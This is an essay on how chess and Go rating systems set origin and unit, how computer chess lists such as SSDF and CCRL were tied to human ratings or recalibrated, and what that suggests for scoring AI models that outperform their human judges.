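# Measuring AI capability when no human is strong enough to judge: what chess and Go ratings can and cannot teach

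## What a rating measures and what an anchor does

A chess rating is a number that summarizes a player's strength based only on who beat whom and how strong the loser was. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, developed for the United States Chess Federation the rating system now in general use. The federation adopted it in 1960, and the world federation, FIDE, followed about ten years later. The same arithmetic has since spread to football, Go, video games and AI chatbot rankings.

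In December 2026 the highest-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, has a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish, the strongest chess program for an ordinary processor, is rated about 3650 by CCRL, a group of volunteers who play programs against one another. Taken at face value, the gap of 846 points means that Carlsen would score roughly one point in every 130 games against Stockfish. But nobody has played such a match, and neither player appears on the other's rating list. Stockfish's rating also varies with the form of chess it plays. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives version 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 at Chess324, which shuffles them in another way. It is not obvious what any of these numbers measures.

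People who test AI models now have the same difficulty. On a growing number of tasks, the best models outperform anyone available to check them, but developers and independent testers still publish scores.

### From results to a number

Elo's system rests on what Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, calls a lone axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected share is

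p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap d | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Federations apply the formula as results come in. They add up a player's expected scores against each opponent, subtract the total from the actual score, and change the rating by the difference times a factor called K. A player rated 2000 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2200, so with K at 10, a win raises the player's rating by 7.6 points and lowers the opponent's by 7.6. Federations choose K as a matter of policy; Regan notes that FIDE makes it four times as large for beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400. People who rate chess programs usually calculate all the ratings at once, by finding the set that best fits all the games. Either way, the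 ratings describe a pool, which is a set of players rated by their results against one another.

### The origin

Only the difference d appears in the formula. Adding 1,000 to every rating in a pool leaves every d unchanged, and therefore every prediction, so no number of games would let us distinguish the new ratings from the old ones. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) states in a footnote that the score "is defined up to a constant". This is the main fact about ratings for anyone comparing them across pools or decades.

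Somebody therefore has to decide where the scale sits. SCCT (2021), a hobby list of chess programs, fixes the program Shredder 13 at 3275 and sets every other rating relative to it. The list would predict games just as well if Shredder were fixed at zero. Anything held fixed to set the scale is called an anchor. Shredder 13 is a convenient anchor because a program run on the same hardware with the same settings will play as well next year as it does today.

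Human federations have no player of constant skill to use as an anchor. The American federation at first aimed to put an average club player at 1500, and the scale's origin has since carried over from one list to the next through the ratings of the players already on it. When both players have the same K, a game only moves points from one to the other and leaves the pool's average unchanged. If the players as a whole get better, or strong ones retire with their points, the scale drifts, meaning that a given rating slowly comes to represent a different level of skill.

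### The unit

A scale also needs a unit, the amount of skill that one point stands for. The choice of unit is partly convention. Bertrand and colleagues write the formula with a free scaling factor, and Elo's 400 is one possible value. A statistician working in natural logarithms would call 174 Elo points one unit. Such relabelling does no harm as long as everybody knows about it.

The shape of the curve is a more serious matter. Elo began with the normal distribution, the bell curve of elementary statistics, and the American federation later changed to the logistic formula given above. Regan puts the expected score for a 200-point advantage at 75% on the older curve and a shade under 76% on the newer one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, likewise find that the two kinds of model usually give very similar fits. That is true in the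 middle of the scale, where most games take place. It is much less true at the ends. Suppose a program scores 99 points out of 100 against some opponent. The logistic curve turns that result into a gap of about 800 points, while a normal curve scaled to give 75% at 200 points turns it into about 690. At 999 points out of 1,000 the two answers are 1,200 and a little over 900. The games are the same in each case, and the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of model. (Draws open up a further choice, since a rating program may include a draw model, which says how often players of given ratings should draw.)

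What a rating point means also depends on the game. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, and Regan argues that this puts a ceiling on chess ratings. Suppose an engine can draw a fixed share of its games, say half, against any opponent, even a perfect one. The perfect player then scores at most 75% against the engine, which the formula converts to a lead of at most 191 points. Regan thinks Go leaves more room for higher ratings because games run to over a hundred moves a side and the margin between winning and losing is so fine. A hundred-point gap predicts the same score near the top of chess as it does in Go, but it may represent a very different improvement in play.

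### Joining two pools

Linking means putting two pools on one scale through players they share. Suppose a chess club rates its members, some hobbyists rate programs, and one program, X, has played in both pools. X is rated 2000 in the club and 300 among the programs. Adding 1,700 to every program's rating makes X's two ratings agree, so this one shared player is enough to set a common origin. The best program, Z, rated 700 on the hobbyists' list, is then rated 2400 on the club's scale.

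That calculation assumes that a point means the same in both pools. Suppose a second program, Y, also plays in both and is rated 2200 in the club and 400 in the program pool. Adding 1,700 puts Y at 2100, which is 100 points too low. X and Y are 200 points apart in the club but 100 apart in the program pool, so each point in the program pool is worth two in the club, and Z belongs at 2800. With X alone, there would have been no way to detect the 400-point error in Z's rating. A second shared player as strong as X would not have helped, because two players at the same level are consistent with any ratio between the two kinds of point. Checking whether the ratio is constant along the whole scale requires a third shared player at yet another level, since a straight line passes through any two points.

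An error in an anchor's rating has a larger effect on estimates for players further from the anchors. X and Y are 100 points apart on the hobbyists' list, and Z is 400 above X. If we extrapolate linearly from X and Y, a 35-point error in Y's club rating moves the estimate for Z by 140 points.

CCRL's two lists for shuffled chess are a real example. By Banks's figures, Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points higher on the Fischer Random list than on the Chess324 list, and Icarus 1.1, a weaker program, is rated 276 points higher. The two programs are 113 points apart on the Fischer Random list and 125 apart on the Chess324 list. Each rating has a stated margin of between 5 and 12 points, so over this short range the units agree about as closely as could be expected.

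Ratings far above human level depend on many such steps. A person plays a weak program, the weak program plays a better one, and so on. Adding up the steps relies on a property that Hamilton and colleagues call the transitivity of odds: if A is a 10 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C, then A is a 100 to 1 favorite over C. In rating points, two gaps of 400 add up to 800. This is an assumption about players, and a direct match between A and C would test it. When A is Stockfish and C is a person, hardly anyone plays that match, and it would provide little information if they did.

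### Why people drop out as anchors

The natural anchor for a chess program is a person with a known rating, but people stop being useful as anchors well before they lose every game.

Suppose two players meet n times and, to keep it simple, never draw. The stronger player's share of the points will scatter around its expected value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). To turn an error in the score into an error in the rating gap, divide by the slope of the Elo curve, which is B·p(1−p), where B = (ln 10)/400. The error in the gap comes out at

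174 / √(n·p(1−p)) points.

Each game thus adds information in proportion to p(1−p). Between equals that product is 0.25. Across a gap of 800 points it is 0.0098, so each game gives about 1/25 as much information. After a hundred games between equals, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 35 points. Reaching the same precision takes about 300 games at a gap of 400 points and about 2,550 at 800.

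The formula is only a rough guide at that distance. In a hundred games across a rating gap of 800, the weaker player can expect to score one point. If the player scores two, the estimated gap is 676, and if the player scores one, it is 798. In more than a third of such matches the player will score none, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite ratings, which is that however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. This condition is not met when one group is people and the other is programs that never lose to them.

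Games between people and computers were scarce even when the two were close in strength. By Regan's count, the notable matches played under tournament conditions over forty years total a few hundred games at most, with no more than about a dozen for any major version of a machine. Estimating a rating difference from twelve games between equals leaves an error of 100 points. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, the result put the machine 58 points ahead, with an error of well over 100 (somewhat less allowing for draws). Swedish testers tied a whole list of computer ratings to games against people, but games between computers alone, as Regan says, "do not connect into the human rating system."

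Designers tried to get around the shortage by playing programs against themselves. Ken Thompson had the chess machine Belle play versions of itself that searched deeper, and found a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply (one move by one side). A follow-up with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond seven ply. Two groups then made opposite forecasts. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, which built Deep Blue's predecessor, projected a rating of 3400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 ply. Hans Berliner's group, after extensive self-play, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-class player in the foreseeable future. In Regan's reading, Deep Blue landed between the two forecasts. Self-play had measured how much better one version was than another, but the forecasters had to guess how much of that gain would carry over to games against people.

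### A test question as an opponent

Statisticians know Elo's formula as the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each player a positive strength, w, and sets the probability that i beats j at

w_i / (w_i + w_j).

With w equal to 10^(rating/400), this is the Elo formula. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928, in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The arbitrary origin of the ratings corresponds to an arbitrary scale for the strengths. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* (2022) notes that multiplying every strength by the same constant changes no prediction, and adds the condition that the strengths sum to one.

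Examiners arrived at the same equation from a different direction. Item response theory is the branch of statistics that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together, from a record of who answered what correctly. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability λ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

e^(λ−δ) / (1 + e^(λ−δ)).

Replacing δ with an opponent's strength gives the Bradley-Terry model, as Hamilton and colleagues show. A correct answer counts as a win against the question, and a wrong answer as a loss.

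They also give a second derivation, which they credit to the psychometrician David Andrich. It uses only the cases where exactly one of two candidates gets a question right. In those cases, the probability that it was the first candidate depends only on the two abilities, because the difficulty of the question cancels out. So in principle any question can be used to compare two candidates, but the comparison takes far longer with a very easy or very hard one, because both candidates will nearly always get it right or both get it wrong.

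This equation lets us treat a benchmark for AI models, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like a chess rating list. Models and questions form one pool. The origin of the scale is again arbitrary, and so is the unit, especially in fuller versions of the theory that give each question its own slope. By the same p(1−p) argument, a question that a model gets right 99 times in 100 gives about 1/25 as much information about the model as one it gets right half the time. A saturated test, on which the best systems all score near the maximum, therefore gives little information about those systems' ability, just as games against a grandmaster give little information about Stockfish's strength.

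The comparison with chess has limits. Questions are never matched against one another, so they are linked only through the models that answer them. Grading also requires a person or some other source for the correct answer, whereas the rules of chess determine who won without an expert.

### Three ways for a scale to fail

Two rating scales can differ in their origin, so that every number on one is too high by the same amount, or in their unit, so that the error grows with distance from the anchor. We can use players rated on both scales to detect both errors and sometimes correct them. But shared players cannot solve a third problem, which is that players differ in more than one kind of skill and a single number cannot represent those differences.

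The simplest case is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, all three players have the same total score, so their fitted ratings are equal and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing, though none is even. Games in which this happens lack transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Bertrand and colleagues name the video game StarCraft II as an example. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations among Go programs and in records of human chess, the game Elo had in mind.

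A single rating can mislead even when there is no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games with a clear order. In one instance, the first player beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the first player averages 1.10 points a round and the second averages 1.40, because the second is much better at beating the weakest player. Elo therefore rates the second player higher and wrongly favors it when the two meet.

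Under these conditions a rating also depends on who else is in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns about clones, players that perform almost identically. If a second copy of B joins the earlier cycle of A, B and C, A has two opponents it can beat and C has two it loses to. A's rating rises and C's falls, though no one plays differently. This matters in practice because chess programs and AI models are both released in families of similar versions.

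The two CCRL lists seem to contain a small case of mixed skills. On the Chess324 list that Banks posted, the programs Halogen 16 and Renegade 1.3.0 are tied at 3708. On the Fischer Random list, Renegade leads by 82 points, 3977 to 3895, with error margins of about 10 points on each rating. Shifting a scale's origin or changing its unit cannot turn a tie into a lead. One of the programs may handle the stranger starting positions better, or something in the testing conditions may suit it, but we can't tell from the lists which explanation is right.

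## The Swedish list: computer ratings tied to games against people

Designers who used self-play to project the strength of their next chess machine could use Ken Thompson's figure for Belle, a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply of search.

### Forecasts from self-play

The data behind that figure were thin. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the published experiments. Thompson's first experiment gave 246 points per ply and his second, with Joe Condon, gave 217, but each match in both lasted only 20 games. By the error formula given earlier, a rating gap estimated from 20 games at a score of about 76% has a standard error of about 90 points, so a single match could hardly distinguish a ply worth 200 points from one worth 120. The depth at which the gains began to shrink is also uncertain. Heinz sees a slight hint of shrinking from six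 ply, Regan puts its start beyond seven, and Hsu's team put it beyond eight.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) forecast a rating of 3400 for a planned successor to the team's machine Deep Thought that would be more than a thousand times as fast. The forecast can be reconstructed from the increase in speed. Each extra ply took about six times as much searching, so a thousandfold increase would allow nearly four more plies. At 200 points per ply, that adds a little under 800 points to Deep Thought's level of about 2600. The forecast was 500 points above Garry Kasparov's record rating, and the team thought the new machine might beat him as soon as 1992.

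Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by a margin worth 58 rating points. Regan cites a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts Deep Blue at 13 ply and a rating of only 2700 to 2750, well below the line through the earlier machines. Hsu's forecast was for 14 or 15 ply, which explains part of the shortfall. Taking off 200 points for each missing ply reduces the forecast to a lead of 100 to 300 points over Kasparov. A six-game match has an error of well over 100 points, so the result can't rule out the lower end of that range. Hsu was too optimistic, but it is hard to say by how much.

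Berliner's group thought that deeper search would not be enough without more chess knowledge. Deep Blue did not test that forecast, because its designers also added a great deal of knowledge. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, wrote that they had learned from an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, to fill gaps in long-range chess knowledge explicitly, and they gave two thirds of the area of their new chip to evaluating positions. Still, anyone who read Berliner's forecast as a prediction that computers would stay below the top players was misled.

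The same paper reports that Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Berliner's Hitech, played well above what Belle's curve predicted for their speed, and that the tapering Thompson saw did not appear when faster machines arrived. Hsu and his coauthors guessed that Belle might never have been tuned for deep search, or that deep searchers might need different knowledge. Heinz later had the commercial program Fritz 6 play itself in 17,150 games at depths of 5 to 12 ply, and found with 95% confidence that the gain from an extra ply did shrink for that program.

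Thompson's basic slope held up better than his tapering. According to Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, the slope held both in games between machines and in games against people. Their own machines provide a rough check. Deep Thought was about 350 points weaker than Kasparov in 1989. Deep Thought 2 searched four to seven times as many positions a second, which is worth about one ply, and its designers put it about 200 points behind him. Self-play would have predicted a gain of 200 points. The actual gain was 150, and part of that came from added chess knowledge.

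### A list with a human origin

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which started its rating list in 1984, entered computers in human tournaments. Its testers were members who used their own computers at home. According to the club's answers to common questions, written in about 1995, 132 testers had helped it play well over 40,000 games by the end of 1994, all at tournament speed and usually in matches of 20. SSDF avoided pairing computers rated more than 400 points apart because such matches provide little information.

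Games between computers determined the differences in their ratings. To set the overall level of the list, SSDF also had computers play several hundred games against people in serious Swedish tournaments, then moved the whole list up or down to match the results. New programs played older ones, and every old game stayed in the calculation even after the computer that played it had dropped off the printed list. A chain of results therefore connected a 1995 program running on a Pentium to the dedicated chess computers that had faced Swedish players in the 1980s.

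The origin did not stay put. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records these changes:

| Year | Points taken off every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then 23 more |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

Between 1985 and 1989, SSDF repeatedly lowered its ratings, by a little over 180 points in total, and never raised them. Chance errors would have led to increases about as often as decreases, so something was pushing the ratings too high. One possible cause, later mentioned by the club's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, is that SSDF had at some points discarded its older games against people because it believed human players had learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses.

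If that is right, a program on fixed hardware is a good anchor for rating other programs but a worse one for a scale based on human ratings, because its results against people can fall while its play stays the same.

SSDF kept the overall level of its ratings unchanged from the summer of 1991. That level was based on 337 tournament games between computers and Swedish players from 1987 to 1991, and SSDF did not manage to arrange any more. In 1995 it still firmly believed that a computer given enough games against Swedish players would end up close to its rating on the list. It also noted that the list agreed fairly well with the results of Aegon, an annual tournament in the Netherlands between people and computers.

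There were signs that the scale was less reliable than this. SSDF had noticed that the list seemed to get "squeezed" as games accumulated, with the top and bottom computers moving closer together, and suspected a flaw in Elo's system. One early rating had also been too high. The Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated chess computer, had a rating of 2057 after 94 games in 1989, but a rating of 1973 after 1,693 games. The difference between human rating scales was uncertain too. SSDF put American ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones in 1995, but a later version of the same text gives the difference as 50.

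### The cut of August 2000

By the end of 1999 the program Chess Tiger had reached a rating of 2696. Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, a post on a computer chess forum, pointed out that only 11 people in the world had a higher FIDE rating, and asked whether this could be right. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, answered that the two kinds of rating were unrelated, apart from both having four digits. Laight replied by quoting SSDF's account of its games against people. Those games did link the two kinds of rating, but the most recent was by then eight years old, and the computers that played in them were far weaker than Chess Tiger.

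Karlsson cut every rating by 100 points in August 2000. In the statement he published with the new list, he wrote that the best programs on the latest hardware were plainly not doing as well against rated humans as the list would suggest. He offered three possible reasons, and said that SSDF did not know which of them, or what mixture, was at work:

- Swedish ratings might differ from international ones.
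- People might have learned how to play against computers.
- A list made from games between computers might suffer from "some kind of 'spreading effect'".

These explanations call for different repairs. A difference between Swedish and international ratings can be fixed by shifting the origin once. If people keep learning, the origin has to be shifted repeatedly. A spreading effect is an error in the size of the unit, so subtracting the same number from every computer's rating can't remove it. The 100-point cut also applied to the old machines whose games had originally fixed the level. If spreading was the cause, those machines' ratings were about right before the cut and 100 points too low after it.

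SSDF based the size of the cut on games between people and computers that an enthusiast, Chris Carson, had compiled. According to the statistician Jeff Sonas, the calculation used about 100 games from 1997 to 2000, against people whose average rating was below 2400. Only two of the events involved really strong players. The computers often ran on different hardware from SSDF's, so Karlsson had to make assumptions about how much the difference affected their playing strength.

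Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analyzed a slightly larger selection from the same source. In 168 games, 30 combinations of program and hardware scored 64.3% against people with an average rating of 2419. That is the expected score of a single program rated 2542, with a 95% interval of 2504 to 2579. With 100 games, the interval would be about 50 points either way. The 100-point correction could therefore easily have been 50 or 150, before counting uncertainty about hardware.

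Karlsson wrote that the relation between a given program's SSDF rating and the rating it would earn against people would most likely never be established, because "so many games against humans will never be played."

### Gains that people did not feel

Three years later, Sonas (2003) returned to the question in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* and calculated performance ratings for the top computers from their games against people. A performance rating is the rating that would predict the score achieved.

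| Years | Performance of top computers against people |
|---|---|
| 1995–97 | 2444 |
| 1998–2000 | 2647 |
| 2001–03 | 2709 |

The second step is only 62 points. On the SSDF list, the top programs of 2003 stood about 200 points above those of three years earlier. Sonas accepted that the new programs would beat the old ones by that much, but he doubted that they had gained as much against grandmasters. He found that even the 62 points came from games against weaker players, while people rated 2550 or more were scoring as well against computers as they had five years before.

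A spreading effect could arise if two programs work in much the same way but one searches 17 moves deep and the other 15. The deeper program searches everything its opponent does and a little more, and that small difference wins it many games. A human opponent would not calculate even 15 moves ahead, so the extra depth matters less against people. Sonas gives opening preparation as a second example. A programmer can play thousands of games against last year's programs to find holes in their stored openings, but exploiting those holes gains few points against people.

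Suppose a grandmaster scores 50% against an old program, and a new program beats the old one by a 200-point margin. Elo's formula predicts that the grandmaster will score 24% against the new program. But if the new program has gained only 62 points against people, the grandmaster will score 41%.

Sonas estimated that faster hardware was adding about 40 points a year to the top of the list and better software about 30. The software figure roughly agrees with *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (Karlsson, 2002), which reported that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points on unchanged hardware in almost three years. Neither estimate was wrong as a measure of how programs did against each other.

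However, the earlier step in Sonas's table is a problem for this explanation. Between 1995–97 and 1998–2000, computers gained 203 points against people, close to the 210 that 70 points a year would give over three years. There is little sign of spreading in the late 1990s, even if there was some in the early 2000s.

### Changing the unit

Ratko Tomic had proposed a different repair in May 2000, before SSDF made its cut. *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (Tomic, 2000) was a reply to a forum member who wanted the list lowered by about 200 points. Tomic objected that the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low, so a shift would help at one end and do damage at the other. All the programs were good at short-range tactics and poor at strategy. In effect, they competed along fewer dimensions than people do, which widened the gaps between their ratings.

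Tomic illustrated the point with a random walk. Two steps of improvement along a single line leave a program two units ahead. If each step may go in either of two perpendicular directions, the average distance falls to 1.80 units, and with three directions to 1.71. This explains why gaps should shrink when players can differ in more ways, but not by how much.

The remedy was to replace the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers, choosing the value that best fit human-computer results at both ends of the list. Replacing 400 with 250, for example, reduces the gap implied by a 75% score from 191 points to 119. Every gap shrinks in the same proportion, so the order of the programs stays the same.

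We can test this roughly with Sonas's figures. Let r be the number of points programs gain against people for each point they gain on the list. The right factor for the list is then 400 times r, and Tomic's range corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 0.75.

| Period | Gain on the list | Gain against people | r | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–97 to 1998–2000 | about 210 | 203 | 0.97 | about 390 |
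| 1998–2000 to 2001–03 | about 200 | 62 | 0.31 | about 120 |
| Whole period | about 410 | 265 | 0.65 | about 260 |

Tomic's range seems to fit the whole period very well, but it is too high for one half and too low for the other. The first list gain is the least certain of these figures because it assumes that Sonas's average of 70 points a year held throughout the late 1990s.

The two halves are also not independent, because both use the middle rating of 2647. If that rating were 70 points too high, computers would have gained about 130 points in each period, and a constant r of about 0.65 would fit. Sonas thought computers had done unusually well against people in those years. But in samples as large as Koroljow's, the standard error of each performance rating is about 19 points, so chance would rarely produce a discrepancy of 70. A change in opponents might produce one, since the computers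 in Sonas's data faced a different mix of people in each period.

SSDF's cut allows another estimate of the factor. Suppose the list was right at about 2000, near the Mephisto Polgar's rating, and 100 points too high for the programs in Carson's games. Those programs performed at 2542, so their list ratings would have been about 2640. That puts them 542 points above the Polgar on the human scale and about 640 above it on the list, which implies a factor of about 340. A factor in Tomic's range would have lowered their ratings by at least 160 points instead of 100.

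All four estimates are below 400, the first only barely, so Tomic was probably right that the unit was wrong. But they range from 120 to 390, and a factor fitted in 2000 would have needed refitting by 2003. Tomic had warned that a new kind of program, or a systematic way for people to play against computers, would require further changes to the factor.

Some evidence suggests that no single factor would have worked even at one moment. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, found that the strongest programs did worse than predicted against people rated more than 100 points below them, and better than predicted against people above 2600. For example, the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, but one field was on average 120 points weaker than the other, so its performance ratings were 2740 and 2620. Two ten-game tournaments are weak evidence,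 since each rating has a standard error of about 150 points, but Sonas reports the pattern from a larger set of games. A human-computer result therefore depends on which humans play, and SSDF's calibration games were mostly against players well below the top.

### After the last matches

When Sonas wrote, the best human players and the best programs were about equally strong. He counted seven drawn matches in a row, including Vladimir Kramnik's 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002 and Kasparov's 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. He saw no compelling evidence that computers would soon pull ahead.

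They did so within about three years. In Regan's table of human-computer events, the machine Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½ to ½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4 to 2 in 2006. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Argentina. Sonas's doubts about the list do not depend on his forecast, because a program that gains only 62 points every three years will still overtake people who do not improve.

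The matches showed which side was stronger but gave SSDF little data for recalibrating its ratings. Hydra's score against Adams corresponds to a lead of about 420 points, with a standard error of about 260. Haworth (2007), in *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!*, observed that the success of computer chess had made it harder to compare the strengths of people and machines, and proposed handicapping engines and analysing the moves in existing games instead.

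SSDF's list had probably drifted again by then. In 2003, Karlsson's *The first chess program to break 2800* reported a rating of 2810 for Shredder 7.04. That August, Sonas, who gave extra weight to games against people, put Shredder at 2700 to 2720. If both figures describe about the same program, the list was again about 100 points too high, three years after SSDF had lowered it by 100. SSDF did not make a second cut in response, and the Chessprogramming wiki's record of corrections ends with the one in 2000.

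*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) is based on 162,991 games played by 435 computers and rates the program Lc0 at 3610, the first rating above 3600. The only link between that rating and human ratings is still the hundred or so games behind Karlsson's cut.

To keep using an old anchor in this way, SSDF needed r to equal 1, so that each point gained against other programs was also a point gained against people. A different value would also have worked if it had been constant and known. Lc0's rating is about 1,070 points above the 2542 that Koroljow calculated for the programs of the late 1990s. If r had been 1 ever since, Lc0 would be rated 3610 on the human scale. At 0.65, the average over Sonas's whole period, it would be about 3240. At 0.31 it would be below 2900, not far from Magnus Carlsen's rating, which nobody believes. More games between computers would measure Lc0's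 lead over other programs more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether its rating on the human scale is closer to 3240 or 3610.

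## The CCRL lists: the same games, different ratings

SSDF's testers began with games against people. Two other groups of hobbyists started rating chess programs in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, and used only games between programs. One is CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists). Heinz van Kempen founded the other, CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament). By May 2026, CCRL's blitz list alone covered 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs.

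With so many games, chance has little effect on the ratings. Stockfish's rating on the blitz list has a stated margin of error of 10 points either way. But in January 2024 CCRL changed one setting in its rating program, and some ratings moved by more than 100 points.

### Equal computing on unequal machines

CCRL's testers use their own computers, and a program plays better on a faster one. CCRL therefore adjusts the thinking time. On the main list, every program gets the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. A tester first runs the speed test built into an old version of Stockfish, number 10, which always searches the same 3,939,338 positions. The reference processor takes 2,054 milliseconds. The rule, which a tester posted under Banks's *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*, is

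minutes for 40 moves = 15 × (tester's time / 2,054).

A computer that finishes the test in half the time gets 7½ minutes.

CCRL originally gave programs 40 minutes for 40 moves on a reference machine with an AMD processor, and used the program Crafty as the speed test. It estimated that this was equivalent to about 15 minutes on a modern computer, so the amount of computing stayed roughly the same when the list was renamed from "40/40" to "40/15". Games from different years can therefore go into one calculation.

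The adjustment is only as accurate as the speed test, which uses Stockfish 10, a program without a neural network. Nearly all the top programs now use one, and they may gain more or less than Stockfish 10 from a newer processor. Programs that can use several processor cores keep that advantage, and CCRL labels them to show it. Lc0 runs its network on a graphics card, which the speed test doesn't measure. A CCRL rating therefore depends on the hardware as well as the program.

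Other rules remove differences that CCRL doesn't want to measure. Testers switch off each program's own store of openings and any learning between games. They start the games from a general collection of openings, up to 12 moves a side. Each tester decides who plays whom, usually in matches of 30 games, and tries to avoid pairings with a rating gap of more than about 400 points. CCRL then uses BayesElo, a program by the computer scientist Rémi Coulom, to calculate ratings from all the games together.

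### How BayesElo treats a draw

Elo's formula predicts a score and makes no distinction between a player who draws every game and one who wins half and loses half. BayesElo predicts wins, draws and losses separately. To do this it needs a draw model, and its model has a single setting, D, measured in rating points. Leaving aside the advantage of playing White, if one program is d points stronger than another, the model gives

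chance that the stronger wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((D−d)/400))

chance that the weaker wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((D+d)/400))

and the remaining probability goes to a draw. In effect, each side has to overcome a handicap of D points to win outright. Between equals the chance of a draw is

1 − 2 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which comes to 27% when D is 97.3 and 50% when D is 192.

A little algebra shows that the chance of a draw also equals (10^(D/200) − 1) times the product of the two sides' chances of winning. So when BayesElo fits ratings with D fixed, one draw has the same effect as one win plus one loss. In Elo's system, two draws have that effect. BayesElo therefore gives draws about twice as much weight, which pulls ratings closer together.

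Here are two imaginary matches of 100 games, each with a score of 57.5%:

| Wins, draws, losses | Gap by Elo's formula | Gap with D = 97.3 | Gap with D = 194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 75, 5 | 53 | 41 | 60 |
| 45, 25, 30 | 53 | 57 | 84 |

Raising D widens both gaps, although the game results stay the same. By default, BayesElo then shrinks the whole scale to bring small gaps closer to Elo's, and it shrinks the scale more when D is higher. The higher D therefore widens these gaps by about 17%, compared with nearly 50% without the shrinking.

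### The refit of January 2024

The default value of D, 97.3, dates from about 2006, when programs were much weaker and drew less often. CCRL was still using it in April 2023, when Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and a developer of the program Komodo, questioned it on a computer chess forum. Kaufman estimated that evenly matched programs on the blitz list were drawing 40% of their games or slightly more, which called for a D of 150 to 160. He argued that the old value was compressing the ratings at the top, and that this might partly explain why CCRL's lists seemed to show no progress when CEGT's did. CEGT used Ordo, a rating program that counts a draw as half a point. CCRL's testers answered that they would gladly use better values but did not know how to calculate them.

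The question came up again in *CCRL question re bayeselo* (Modern Times, 2024). Modern Times, a CCRL tester who posts under that name, ran all the games of the 40/15 list through Ordo, which estimated that equal opponents drew 49.59% of the time. This corresponds to a D of about 189. BayesElo also has a command that estimates D and White's advantage from the games. Another tester, Gabor Szots, ran it and got a D of 194. Modern Times wondered why BayesElo did not do this by default.

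Within days, CCRL recalculated all its lists with the command. On 14 January it announced that the rating gap between the top and bottom programs had widened and was now similar to the gap in Ordo's ratings.

Marcel Vanthoor, who wrote the program Rustic, missed the announcement and asked four days later, in *CCRL rating list* (Vanthoor, 2024), why so many programs had dropped by about 120 points. He had expected Rustic to be rated 2170, but it was now at about 2050. Programs below 2400 had lost 100 points or more, many of those around 2900 to 3000 had hardly moved, and Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. Shortly before, many of the same weaker programs had risen by about 70 points when CCRL removed games played at old time limits, and neither change came from new results.

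If Vanthoor correctly recalled Stockfish's gain, Stockfish's lead over Rustic grew by 170 points, or about 11%. Kaufman, replying to Vanthoor, also put the expansion at somewhat over 10%. Tomic had wanted to correct the same kind of error in the unit on the Swedish list, but here the error had nothing to do with people. CCRL's stated margins did not include this error, because they cover only chance in the game results and assume that the draw model is right.

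BayesElo now re-estimates D every time CCRL updates a list. If the newest programs draw more often, D will rise, and the ratings of programs that no longer play will change too.

### One setting for all levels

The refit replaced an outdated constant with a better one, but some forum members objected to using a constant at all. In BayesElo's model, the chance of a draw depends only on the difference between two ratings, so two programs rated 2000 should draw as often as two rated 3700. Kaufman had argued that this would make an advantage on the borderline between a win and a draw worth the same number of rating points at every level, even though counting draws as wins hardly helps a beginner and helps a top program enormously.

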